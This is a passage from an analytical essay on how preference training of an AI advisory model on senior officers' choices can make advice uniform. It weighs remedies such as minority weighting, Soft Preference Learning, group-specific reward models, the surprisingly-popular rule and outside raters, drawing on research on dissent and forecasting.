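The outcome depends on the number of officers (N − 1, where N includes the AI), the weight the AI gives each officer (λ₁) and the weight each officer gives the AI (λ₂). A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Lock-in occurs when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The officers reach the truth at or below this threshold, but above it the group becomes certain of a wrong figure. Chance errors in the early measurements are enough to cause this, even if the officers share no error at the start.

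With 100 officers, both weights need only be above 0.1 for lock-in. But this threshold assumes that the weight the AI gives each officer doesn't shrink as the number of officers grows. If training works more like an average, each of the 100 officers gets a weight of 0.01, and lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, which means the officers would have to trust the AI more than themselves. A captain in her first month on a staff might do that, but a colonel with twenty years' experience of river crossings probably wouldn't.

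Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, which debated topics from an online forum and repeatedly consulted another copy that summarized their views. The group's opinions converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the copies how much to trust the summary and gave them no new facts.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. The trend in variety turned downward when new versions of the models arrived. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. Among the heaviest users, variety declined after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. People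 may also have stopped raising bad ideas, so a decline in variety doesn't by itself show that they came to hold false beliefs.

An army could weaken the loop by recording each colonel's own estimate before showing the model's. A slower version of the same problem would be harder to prevent. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue, without data of their own, that commanders develop intuition by repeatedly making their own judgments, and that relying on AI takes away that practice. Today's captains will be the raters in fifteen years, and if they have mostly approved plans that a model wrote, their picks will add little to what the model already contains.

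### What juniors could gain

A captain ordinarily learns from whichever colonels she serves under. One of them may be a poor planner who never explains his decisions. A model trained on several hundred colonels could give her better advice than he does and introduce her to reasoning she would not otherwise have met. March's simulation supports the claim about better advice, because members who adopted the code learned from something more accurate than the average colleague.

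How the model presents its advice determines whether it also broadens what captains hear. Suppose 60 of 100 colonels favour Plan A, the single crossing site, and 40 favour Plan B. If each colonel teaches one captain, 60 captains hear the case for A and 40 hear the case for B. If all 100 captains instead ask a model that was trained on the colonels' picks and writes Plan A 98 percent of the time, only about two will see Plan B. But if a model trained on the same picks gives the best case for each plan, all 100 will hear both cases instead of the one they would have heard from a colonel.

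The choices Park's participants made suggest some demand for this kind of advice. McVay and colleagues propose future research on whether systems like theirs could help people understand trade-offs and find better alternatives.

Explanations carry a risk, however, because they can lower people's resistance to an algorithm, as in the Israeli experiments, and that helps only if the algorithm's advice is good. A colonel's pick doesn't include his reasons, so a model trained only on picks may justify his favourite plan with arguments from its general training data, and a captain could mistake these for the colonel's experience. Recording officers' reasons, as Jensen proposes, would reduce that problem. An army should also check that its model can still argue for the less popular plan, since Dierking and colleagues found that heavy training can damage this ability.

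Uniform advice can be an advantage. March calculated that in a contest between two sides, a higher average performance improves the odds of winning, however much the results vary. Variety is valuable in itself when there are many competitors and only the best one wins. An army with one main enemy might therefore accept a model that made its plans more alike if it also made them better on average. But March's calculation assumes that the two sides perform independently, and an enemy who learned that every brigade crossed at a single site could prepare for it.

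Captains could get much of the model's benefit and still form their own views by writing a plan before consulting it, then asking it for the strongest objection. A captain who had chosen four sites might learn from the colonels' experience that she lacked the engineers to build them all before dawn. If the army kept her first draft, it would also have a record of what she thought before the model influenced her. The model's engineers could use such drafts to see whether captains' own ideas were becoming more alike.

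## Would giving dissent more weight help?

Giving minority picks more weight in training helps only if the dissenters are more likely to be right than the majority, and a count of picks can't show whether they are. The extra weight usually replaces one dominant answer with another, and it boosts careless mistakes as much as good judgment. It is safer to show officers the majority's view alongside the best case against it. Experiments suggest that dissent helps people largely by making them think harder, which it can do even when the dissenters are wrong.

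### What sincere dissent does for a group

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a group can get the benefits of dissent by asking someone to play devil's advocate. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. The researchers had scripted every argument that a participant saw. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In different versions of the experiment, the third also agreed, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

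Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew that she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew that she believed it. After eight rounds of discussing a management problem, participants who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those in any other condition, including those who knew the advocate believed her argument. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part, since they can't hope to change her mind.

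The script makes this good evidence that sincerity matters, but producing more solutions doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) came closer to ordinary working life by studying 201 employees and managers. They formed groups of three whose members either all favoured the same option or were split, and had some groups of each kind use a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

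A later experiment, reported in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), tested whether 135 groups of three would choose the best of four job candidates. Most groups faced a hidden profile, meaning that members had to pool their facts to find the best candidate.

| Members' opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
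|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Dissent therefore helped even when every dissenter was wrong, apparently because those groups talked for longer and brought out more of the facts. In one of the unanimous groups, members exchanged no facts and just named their favourite and chose him. The evidence that wrong dissent helps comes from a few groups and is only just statistically significant, and Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit in 1985. There is much stronger evidence that having one member who was right helps.

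Other research supports using assigned critics. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as evidence that devil's advocates and similar techniques improve group decisions, although they suspect that some of the gain comes from a more orderly discussion. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, explain that this research compares such groups with ones that rely on an expert's advice and have no organized conflict. The two sets of findings don't conflict, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. Sincere and assigned dissent may also work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) gave groups a series of decisions about money. Only groups whose members disagreed and who also used a devil's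 advocate were less inclined to keep funding a losing option.

It is less clear whether dissent helps outside the laboratory. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a synthesis of 78 articles, notes that four decades of research on disagreement about strategy had produced inconsistent findings.

In all these experiments, people hear an objection and can reconsider. A colonel's pick for Plan B contains no objection, and fitting a reward model to it only changes a score. So the research supports letting officers hear dissent, but it doesn't show that engineers should give dissenting picks more weight.

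### Counting minority picks several times

The simplest form of dissent-weighted feedback counts each minority pick w times. Suppose 80 of 100 colonels pick Plan A, which uses one crossing site, and 20 pick Plan B, which uses four. Weighting changes the odds in favour of A from 4 to 4/w. Standard training with β at 0.1 then raises those odds to the tenth power. If the reference model was equally likely to write either plan, a fully trained model behaves as follows.

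| Weight on minority picks (w) | Weighted odds for Plan A | Model writes Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 99.9999% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 95% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.67 | 2% |

As w rises from 3 to 5, the model switches from almost always writing Plan A to usually writing Plan B. For each plan to appear at least one time in five, w has to be between about 3.5 and 4.6. If β is 0.01, that range narrows to between about 3.95 and 4.06.

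No single weight suits every question. A weight of 4 balances an 80–20 split, but when the colonels split 60–40, the same weight makes the model write the majority's answer only about once in 18,000 requests. With a weight of w, a minority plan becomes the model's usual advice once its share of the colonels' picks exceeds 1/(1 + w), instead of one half. That threshold is 20 percent when w is 4.

This helps only if minorities of that size are usually right. Suppose colonels split 80–20 on 100 questions and the majority is right on 70 of them. The model answers about 70 correctly without weighting, but only about 34 with w at 5.

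Weighting does even more harm when the minority picks are mistakes. If all 100 colonels prefer Plan A but each hastily picks the wrong plan one time in five, the picks again split about 80 to 20. With w at 5, the model would write Plan B nine times in ten, although no colonel prefers it. Engineers could detect these mistakes by showing each colonel the same pair twice. Only about 4 percent would pick Plan B both times by accident, compared with nearly 20 percent if 20 of the colonels preferred it. Engineers could then give extra weight only to dissent that a colonel repeats.

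Officers who know about the weighting can also exploit it. If w is 5, the 80 colonels who prefer Plan A would lose to the other 20. But if 31 of the 80 deliberately picked Plan B, Plan A would become the minority view, with 49 picks. The engineers would count those picks as 245 against 51, and Plan A would win. Few colonels would organize a scheme this elaborate, but one who wanted more influence could pick whichever plan he expected his colleagues to reject.

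A more defensible scheme bases weights on accuracy. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, studied how to combine answers from several language models, but their proof applies equally to people. If raters' errors are independent and a rater picks the better of two answers with probability x, the best possible weight for her vote is

log(x / (1 − x))

A colonel who is right 80 percent of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, so the better colonel should outvote three who are right 60 percent of the time. A colonel who does no better than a coin toss gets no weight. If all the colonels are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a simple majority is best, so a vote doesn't get extra weight just for being in the minority.

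The weak assumption is that the colonels judge independently. If 80 colonels learned to prefer single sites from the same few instructors, their 80 picks provide much less evidence than 80 independent judgments would. This is the best argument for discounting a majority, but the engineers would need to know how much the colonels' errors overlap. Ai and colleagues estimate accuracy from agreement when they have no answer key, but that wouldn't be safe here, because colonels who share an orthodoxy would agree with one another and look accurate even if they were wrong.

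### Matching the spread of opinion

Another option is to leave the picks alone and change what training tries to maximize. The penalty in standard training keeps the model's output varied and also keeps it close to the reference model, and β controls both at once. Slocum and colleagues separate the two in a method called Soft Preference Learning. A new setting, α, rewards variety, while β now controls only closeness to the reference model. If p is the share of raters who prefer Plan A, and q₀ and q are the chances that the reference model and the trained model write it, the best solution is

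q/(1 − q) = [q₀/(1 − q₀)]^(β/α) × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/α)

When α equals β, this is the standard formula. When α is 1 and the reference model is neutral, the model's output matches the raters' split. If raters favour Plan A 80–20 and β is 0.1, the model writes Plan B about once in a million requests under standard training, once in 17 if α is 0.5, and once in 5 if α is 1. Raising α also reduces the influence of pretraining. If the reference model is 100 times as likely to write Plan A as Plan B, this multiplies the final odds of Plan A by 100 under standard training but by only 1.6 when α is 1.

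Raising a finished model's temperature also adds variety, but the text soon turns to nonsense. In one story from Slocum and colleagues' tests, fragments of computer code appeared in the middle of an airport scene. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than raising the temperature did on all nine combinations of measures they tried. On the hardest school mathematics problems, it needed 84 attempts to match what standard training achieved in 128.

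The method worked best with α between the standard setting and full proportionality, possibly because a model that reproduces the spread of the raters' preferences also reproduces their mistakes. If a fifth of the picks are mistakes, a proportional model will write the worse plan a fifth of the time. Staged dissent would have little effect, since 5 insincere colonels in 100 can add only about 5 percentage points to a plan's share. But a captain who asks once gets one plan, and she can't tell from it whether 80 colonels preferred it or 20.

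Dierking and colleagues' method lets developers choose the mix of approaches. An army could decide that half of all crossing plans should use several sites, however the colonels are split. During training, a second language model classifies each plan by approach, and a penalty grows as the overall mix moves away from the target. A setting controls how closely training follows the target. If standard training would favour single sites by 58 to 1 and the target is an even split, a halfway setting gives odds of about 7.6 to 1, or single-site plans 88 percent of the time.

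In theory, this method changes only how often each approach appears. Among plans with several sites, the model is still most likely to produce those the reward model scores highest, whereas Soft Preference Learning also makes badly scored plans more common. Dierking and colleagues have tried the method in only two small tests. The method also gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the target, and that could be a general who already prefers one plan.

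### A separate reward model for each group

Another method, MaxMin-RLHF (2024), sorts the raters into groups, fits a reward model to each, and trains the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Suppose one group of colonels prefers Plan A, another prefers Plan B, and both feel equally strongly. If the reference model favors neither plan, the trained model will produce each plan half the time, whether the groups number 50 and 50 or 95 and 5.

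In practice, small groups get less protection than that. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) simulated a majority of raters who liked positive film reviews and a minority who liked short ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority about as well as the majority only when the minority made up at least about 20 percent of the raters. Below that, the minority made too few picks to fit a good reward model for them.

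Their own method learns from everyone's picks which features of an answer matter, then how much weight each group puts on each feature. In tests on film reviews, mathematics and dialogue, it beat MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20 percent in head-to-head comparisons. This approach would suit colonels, who presumably agree about fuel, timing and most other parts of a crossing plan. The engineers would need the dissenters' picks mainly to learn how the dissenters differ from the majority on the number of sites.

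Engineers don't have to know in advance which group each rater belongs to. Mukherjee and colleagues assumed known groups, but they note that the 2024 method includes a way to infer them. Gopinadh and colleagues automatically sorted their 60 simulated raters into clusters and trained a reward model for each. Agreement with raters' picks rose from 47 to 68 percent, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The clusters only partly matched the real groups. The groups also differed in how long and how technical they liked answers to be, which software can detect much more easily than a different belief about drones.

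In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) sorted people into groups by training two models on conversations in which people sought emotional support and rated the help they got. They assigned each person to the model that better predicted that person's conversations, retrained each model on the conversations of the people assigned to it, and repeated this ten times. Their final system predicted ratings more accurately, especially for the minority. But they defined the minority as people who were often dissatisfied, which is different from holding a particular opinion, and their system predicted ratings rather than writing advice.

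These methods aim at fairness between groups, which makes sense when people want different things. But how long a bridge survives under drone attack is a question of fact, and a group that is wrong about it has no claim to half of the model's plans. Protecting the worst-served group also gives officers a reason to form their own group. Five colonels who would cross without engineers could get as much of the output as the other 95. An army could prevent that by fixing the groups in advance, for example by branch, but then it might miss a disagreement that divides officers within every branch.

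### Asking colonels to predict one another's picks

Raters also know something about their colleagues' opinions, which none of the methods so far uses. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and what share of others would say yes. Most people said yes, which is wrong. They expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who correctly said no expected to be outnumbered. As a result, "no" got more votes than people had predicted. Prelec, Seung and McCoy propose choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

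Suppose 70 of 100 colonels pick Plan A and 30 pick Plan B. Those who pick A expect 90 percent of the panel to pick A, and those who pick B expect 80 percent to pick A. The average prediction for A is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87 percent. Plan A got only 70 percent, so Plan B did better than predicted and is the surprisingly popular answer. If the colonels who picked A had predicted 60 percent for A and the others 50 percent, the average would have been 57 percent, and Plan A would have won under this rule as well as by majority vote.

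To see why this might lead to the truth, suppose 90 percent of colonels would pick single sites if single sites were sound, and 60 percent would still pick them out of habit if drones had made them dangerous. The colonels know both figures but not which situation they are in, so they predict a share between 60 and 90 percent. If only 60 percent pick single sites, that is below the average prediction, which suggests single sites have become dangerous.

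The rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48 percent on capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split. Weighting votes by confidence worked less well, because people on both sides of a question tended to be about equally sure.

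The art results are the most relevant to a panel of seniors. When shown a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule in effect cut the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 percent to about 25 percent. Giving minority picks a fixed weight of 3 would have lowered the threshold as much, but on every question, while the surprisingly popular rule lowers it only where voters predict that few others will choose the high price.

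Officers know their institution's orthodoxy, so they can probably predict how their colleagues will pick. But the rule can identify the right answer only if some of them have evidence for it. Prelec and colleagues accept that it can fail when the available evidence is misleading. A small difference can also decide the result when nearly everyone agrees. If 96 of 100 colonels pick Plan A and the average prediction is 97, the rule selects the other four's plan by one point, even if they have no good reason for it. An army should require a much larger margin before overruling the majority.

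Dissenters can also lie about their predictions. In the example where the average prediction was 57 percent, Plan A won. If all 30 supporters of Plan B had said they expected everyone to pick Plan A, the average would have been 72 percent and Plan B would have won. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that rewards raters for accurate predictions and for picks that turn out to be more common than predicted, so that raters score highest by answering honestly.

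The rule is also less useful for AI raters. Ai and colleagues adapted it to language models, calculating the predictions from how often the models had agreed in the past. They proved that, when errors are independent, the right answer's average lead is at least as large under a majority vote as under the rule. They think the rule helps with people because people share biases that are weaker in language models. An army that replaced some of its colonels with AI raters would therefore have less reason to use the rule.

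The army could most easily use the rule to flag cases for review. It could ask the colonels one extra question about each pair of plans, identify the pairs where the surprisingly popular plan differs from the majority's choice, and investigate those before training on them.

### Showing both views

A model could also give the majority's plan and then the best case against it, with the number of colonels on each side. A captain would read that 80 colonels preferred one site and 20 preferred four sites, and that the 20 feared drones would destroy the only bridge.

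Nemeth's results are a reason for care in how a model presents dissent. A model that makes up an objection is playing devil's advocate. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes a system that protects group members who are afraid to speak by presenting their real objections as the AI's own, but this also hides that anyone sincerely holds the view. Reporting that 20 unnamed colonels hold it would preserve that information. Nemeth's participants saw only typed comments from someone behind a partition, so sincere dissent can work in writing, but her experiments don't show whether it still works when a machine passes it on.

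A real dissenter should therefore write the objection if possible. The Catholic Church dropped the office of devil's advocate in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, one of her fiercest critics, to argue against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that he made the Church examine the evidence more carefully. An army could ask one of the 20 colonels to write a page for the model to draw on.

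Wrong dissent does less harm here than in any scheme that changes scores, because the captain can read the argument and reject it. It might also help her, as it helped the groups choosing a job candidate. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a single challenge to a unanimous majority "actually liberates people", even if the challenger is wrong. But three-quarters of the groups whose dissenters were all wrong still chose the wrong candidate. Groups with dissent also took about 26 minutes to decide, compared with 15 for unanimous ones, and a staff under fire may not have the extra time.

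The army could report a dissenting view only if several colonels picked it twice and gave a reason, which would help filter out mistakes and eccentric opinions. This would also make dissent harder to stage, because anyone staging it would need an argument that survives a captain's scrutiny. Always stating how many colonels held each view would keep readers from mistaking five dissenters for half the panel.

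### Protecting dissenters whose picks are on file

A colonel who regularly picks against the orthodoxy may not want his promotion board to know. How exposed he is depends on the method. Soft Preference Learning and simple weighting can work from the total picks for each pair, but accuracy weights and automatic grouping need each rater's full history. The surprisingly popular rule needs no names, but rewarding raters for honest predictions requires a record of who made them.

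Replacing names with numbers helps, but it isn't enough. Fu and colleagues sorted people into groups using only their conversations and ratings, and a commander could do something similar with picks. If he remembered how one colonel had argued about three river crossings, he might find the only matching record and read the rest of that colonel's opinions.

An office outside the colonels' chain of command should therefore hold the individual records and give the engineers only what their method requires. It could delete the link between names and picks once the colonels have finished their repeat ratings, but the army would then lose the long-term record it needs for accuracy weights. Officers may recognize a colleague's writing style, so the office could have software reword the written reasons and ask each author to approve the result. It should also withhold results for very small groups.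 If the panel includes only one engineer, a note that "the engineers preferred four sites" identifies her to everyone who knows the panel.

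## Would outside raters help?

Outside raters would probably help more by raising objections and proposing plans than by adding votes. People from neighbouring fields sometimes solve problems that insiders couldn't, but when they judge new ideas, they seem to mark down the most unusual ones much as insiders do. Outsiders also aren't clearly better than intelligence analysts at forecasting. And if an army added a few outsiders to a panel of colonels, preference training could erase almost all their influence.

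### What people from other fields contribute

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the prize board, insisted that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem with a clock.

Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied a modern version of the prize. InnoCentive, an online company, posts research problems that firms have failed to solve and pays for solutions. Outsiders solved 49 of 166 problems from the laboratories of 26 firms, or about 30 percent. In a survey of 320 people who had submitted solutions, each one-point increase in a problem's distance from the solver's own field, on a seven-point scale, raised the odds of winning by about 3 percent. The 30 percent success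 rate is better evidence that outsiders can help, because the effect of distance is small and only weakly significant, and the sample included just 39 winners.

The firms' own scientists still had to write the problem statements, set the criteria and pick the winners, though. Only about 1 submission in 22 won a prize, and they had to reject the rest. A laboratory can test whether a new chemical process works, but a staff has no equally simple way to check an outsider's plan for crossing a river.

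Outsiders may also stay away from a field while a famous person dominates it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while active in research. It compared the small fields where they had worked with similar fields whose stars were still alive. After a death, papers by the star's collaborators fell by about 21 percent relative to the comparison fields, while papers by everyone else rose by nearly 9 percent. Among papers in the top 1 percent for citations, the rise was about 38 percent. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no earlier work in the field. They took up its central questions but drew more on recent research and work from elsewhere.

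Few of the stars had been in a position to exclude these outsiders. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure was usually enough to discourage outsiders.

If officers and their civilian advisers behave the same way, an outsider invited onto a celebrated general's panel may not give her honest opinion. A model could also extend the general's influence by continuing to apply his judgment after he retires. But the comparison with an army is loose. Citations measure attention, not accuracy, and Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their findings even to differently organized sciences.

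### Do outsiders judge new ideas better?

Both of those studies are about people who produce ideas, whereas raters judge them. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment on judging that they ran inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. Only some of the researchers worked on the disease. The researchers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or how others had scored it.

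Researchers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a gap of about one point between the closest and the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws. This could also distort a choice between two plans. An engineer who knows bridges but not drones will see most of the weaknesses in a plan that relies on heavy bridging and few in one that relies on drones for protection, so she may pick the second because she understands it less.

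The experiment also measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. The penalty didn't depend on how far the rater's field was from the proposal. An army that replaced some of its colonels with accomplished outsiders might therefore still reject a strange but sound plan.

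Nobody knew which proposals were good, so the novel ones may have deserved their low scores. All the raters came from one university, and even those whose work was furthest from the disease may have shared the university's habits of thought. Raters from another institution might have been more or less open to novelty.

### Intelligence analysts against outside forecasters

Forecasting lets researchers eventually find out who was right. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran tournaments in which volunteers forecast world events. Karvetski (2021) reports in *Superforecasters* that the best volunteers were over 30 percent more accurate than intelligence analysts who forecast the same events with access to classified information. Karvetski wrote this for Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by such people.

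The claim goes further than the evidence. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the research consultancy Arb (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), traces it to a comparison between the analysts' own prediction market, on a classified network, and several ways of combining the volunteers' forecasts. The best method used forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well as elite ones, gave more weight to people with good records and relevant expertise, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent. The researchers chose this method after seeing the results, although several others did nearly as well. When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they only roughly matched the analysts, and a plain average of their forecasts was notably worse.

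Outsiders without secret information could match analysts who had it, which is still impressive. But most of their advantage seems to have come from choosing good forecasters and combining their answers well, and an army could do both with its own officers. One reader of the review also pointed out that the analysts may have been working outside their specialties. An expert on the Horn of Africa, for example, might have been guessing the price of the rouble.

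A related study compared insiders with other insiders. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, put the questions behind 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports to the classified prediction market. Five analysts who hadn't worked on the reports translated the reports' wording into probabilities, and by that measure the market was more accurate. But the analysts had also recorded their own forecasts, and Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, found that their estimates of what the reports meant closely followed their own opinions. The accuracy of the reports is therefore uncertain.

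The five analysts' forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. Their average error was 0.194, against 0.188 for the market, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25. After they read the reports, their error fell to 0.150. An institution may therefore get a useful second opinion from another of its offices, provided the two offices don't make the same error.

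The best evidence for trusting insiders comes from a Canadian government unit whose analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the country's leaders, according to Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts the unit made over about six years. Ninety-four percent correctly put the probability of an event above or below 50 percent. The forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best experts in Tetlock's early research. The analysts were also underconfident, unlike the NATO officials whose quick estimates were far too certain.

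These analysts forecast for a living, wrote down numerical probabilities and were accountable for their reports, so their results tell us more about what careful staff work can achieve than about how a colonel compares plans in an afternoon. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts too vague to score, but the results were still good when they assigned those forecasts rough values. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, again found that the forecasts were accurate but underconfident, and found no sign that the analysts had done well mainly because their topics were easy.

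Neither Canadian study put the same questions to outsiders, so we don't know whether they would have done better or worse. Both studies also scored only the forecasts that analysts chose to make. A unit could be right 94 percent of the time and still miss something important that it never thought to forecast.

Insiders can also be good at their work and poor at checking their methods. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the intelligence profession took its standards of good analysis from a few prestigious insiders, whose "common sense" substituted for systematic testing. Outsiders who know how to run such tests could help an army even if they can't tell a good crossing plan from a bad one.

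### Adding five outsiders to a panel

Outsiders can improve a panel's average even if each is much less accurate than the insiders. In the earlier bridging example, the colonels shared an error of 10 minutes, and their individual estimates varied with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, which gave a panel of 25 a mean squared error of 116.

Suppose outsiders replace five of the colonels. The outsiders share no error, but their estimates scatter by 40 minutes, so each outsider's estimate has a mean squared error of 1,600, against 500 for a colonel's. But only 20 of the 25 estimates now contain the shared error, so it falls from 10 minutes to 8, and its square falls from 100 to 64. The scatter adds (20 × 400 + 5 × 1,600)/25² = 25.6, so the panel's mean squared error falls from 116 to 89.6.

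| Panel of 25 | Shared part | Scatter | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 colonels | 100 | 16 | 116 | 10.8 |
| 20 colonels, 5 outsiders | 64 | 25.6 | 89.6 | 9.5 |
| 6 colonels, 19 outsiders | 5.8 | 52.5 | 58.2 | 7.6 |
| 25 outsiders | 0 | 64 | 64 | 8.0 |
| 20 colonels, 5 outsiders with the colonels' shared error | 100 | 25.6 | 125.6 | 11.2 |

With these figures, the best panel is mostly outsiders, plus a few colonels for their precision. In the last row, the outsiders make the same mistake as the colonels, so they add scatter and correct nothing. Like the newcomers in March's simulation, outsiders help only if their mistakes are different.

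The result depends on the size of the colonels' shared error. If it is less than about 5 minutes, the five outsiders make the panel worse, because the scatter they add outweighs the shared error they remove. An army therefore has most to gain from outsiders on questions where it has reason to doubt its own experts, such as how fast engineers can build a bridge under drone attack, and little reason to consult them on questions such as how much fuel a truck burns.

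### Why the same outsiders can lose every vote

This arithmetic applies to averaged estimates, but preference training usually asks raters to choose between options. Suppose 20 colonels pick Plan A, with its single crossing site, and five outsiders pick Plan B. With that 80–20 split, a fully trained model with β at 0.1 almost never writes Plan B, so adding the outsiders changes almost nothing.

Outside raters have far more influence if the colonels already disagree. Suppose 15 of 25 colonels prefer Plan A, so the trained model writes it 98 percent of the time. The army then replaces five colonels with outsiders who all pick Plan B, leaving 12 colonels for Plan A and 8 for Plan B. Plan B now leads 13 to 12, and the model writes Plan A only 31 percent of the time. A few outsiders can therefore decide a question the army is still debating, but they have little effect when it has an orthodoxy,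 which is when it most needs them.

Giving the outsiders' picks more weight would increase their influence whether they were right or wrong. It would often be better to ask everyone for an estimate and take the average, which, unlike a vote, takes account of how far apart the two groups are. Suppose the single site is the better choice only if a bridge is likely to survive for at least an hour. Twenty colonels estimate 65 minutes and five outsiders estimate 35. A vote on the plans still favours the single site 20 to 5, but the average estimate is 59 minutes, which favours four sites.

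This also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. An outsider who wanted four sites could answer "5 minutes". The engineers could prevent that by using the median, the middle answer, but the median here is 65 minutes, so the colonels' view would prevail again. Keeping the average and paying raters for accuracy would be a better safeguard, at least for estimates that an exercise can later check.

Another option is to keep the outsiders on a separate panel. If 38 of 40 colonels but only 24 of 40 outsiders picked Plan A, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. It wouldn't show which group was right, but the engineers would know to ask both for their reasons before training on that pair.

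### What outsiders cost

Secrecy is the most obvious difficulty. An army could remove unit names, locations and equipment ranges from a plan before showing it to outsiders, but sometimes which plan is better depends on those details. If it instead required raters to have security clearances, many of them would probably have already worked for the armed forces or their suppliers. Still, insiders may overestimate the importance of what outsiders can't see. The discussion of Arb's review mentions experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information simply because it was secret.

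Outsiders also lack tacit knowledge, such as a colonel's sense that an approach road can't handle the traffic. That knowledge matters most when all the options are fairly good. In the grant experiment, Boudreau and colleagues found signs that the closest experts were better at telling the strongest proposals apart, and they doubted that averaging scores from more distant raters could make up for this. So outsiders might usefully challenge the assumptions behind a set of plans, while colonels choose among the plans that remain.

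Outside raters are less accountable than officers, which has a drawback and an advantage. A civilian who picks a bad plan won't have to carry it out, and she may never hear what happened to those who did. But she also has no promotion board to please. To make outsiders more accountable, an army could keep a record of each one's predictions and stop inviting those who did badly.

Outside raters have their own orthodoxies. If an AI company hired the raters for an army's model, it might choose people who shared its views on what makes a good answer, including how cautious the answer should be, much as OpenAI did with InstructGPT's contractors. A defence contractor's staff might sincerely overrate the equipment they build. If five drone engineers all believed that drones would stop any attack on a bridge, their agreement would be no better evidence than agreement among the colonels.

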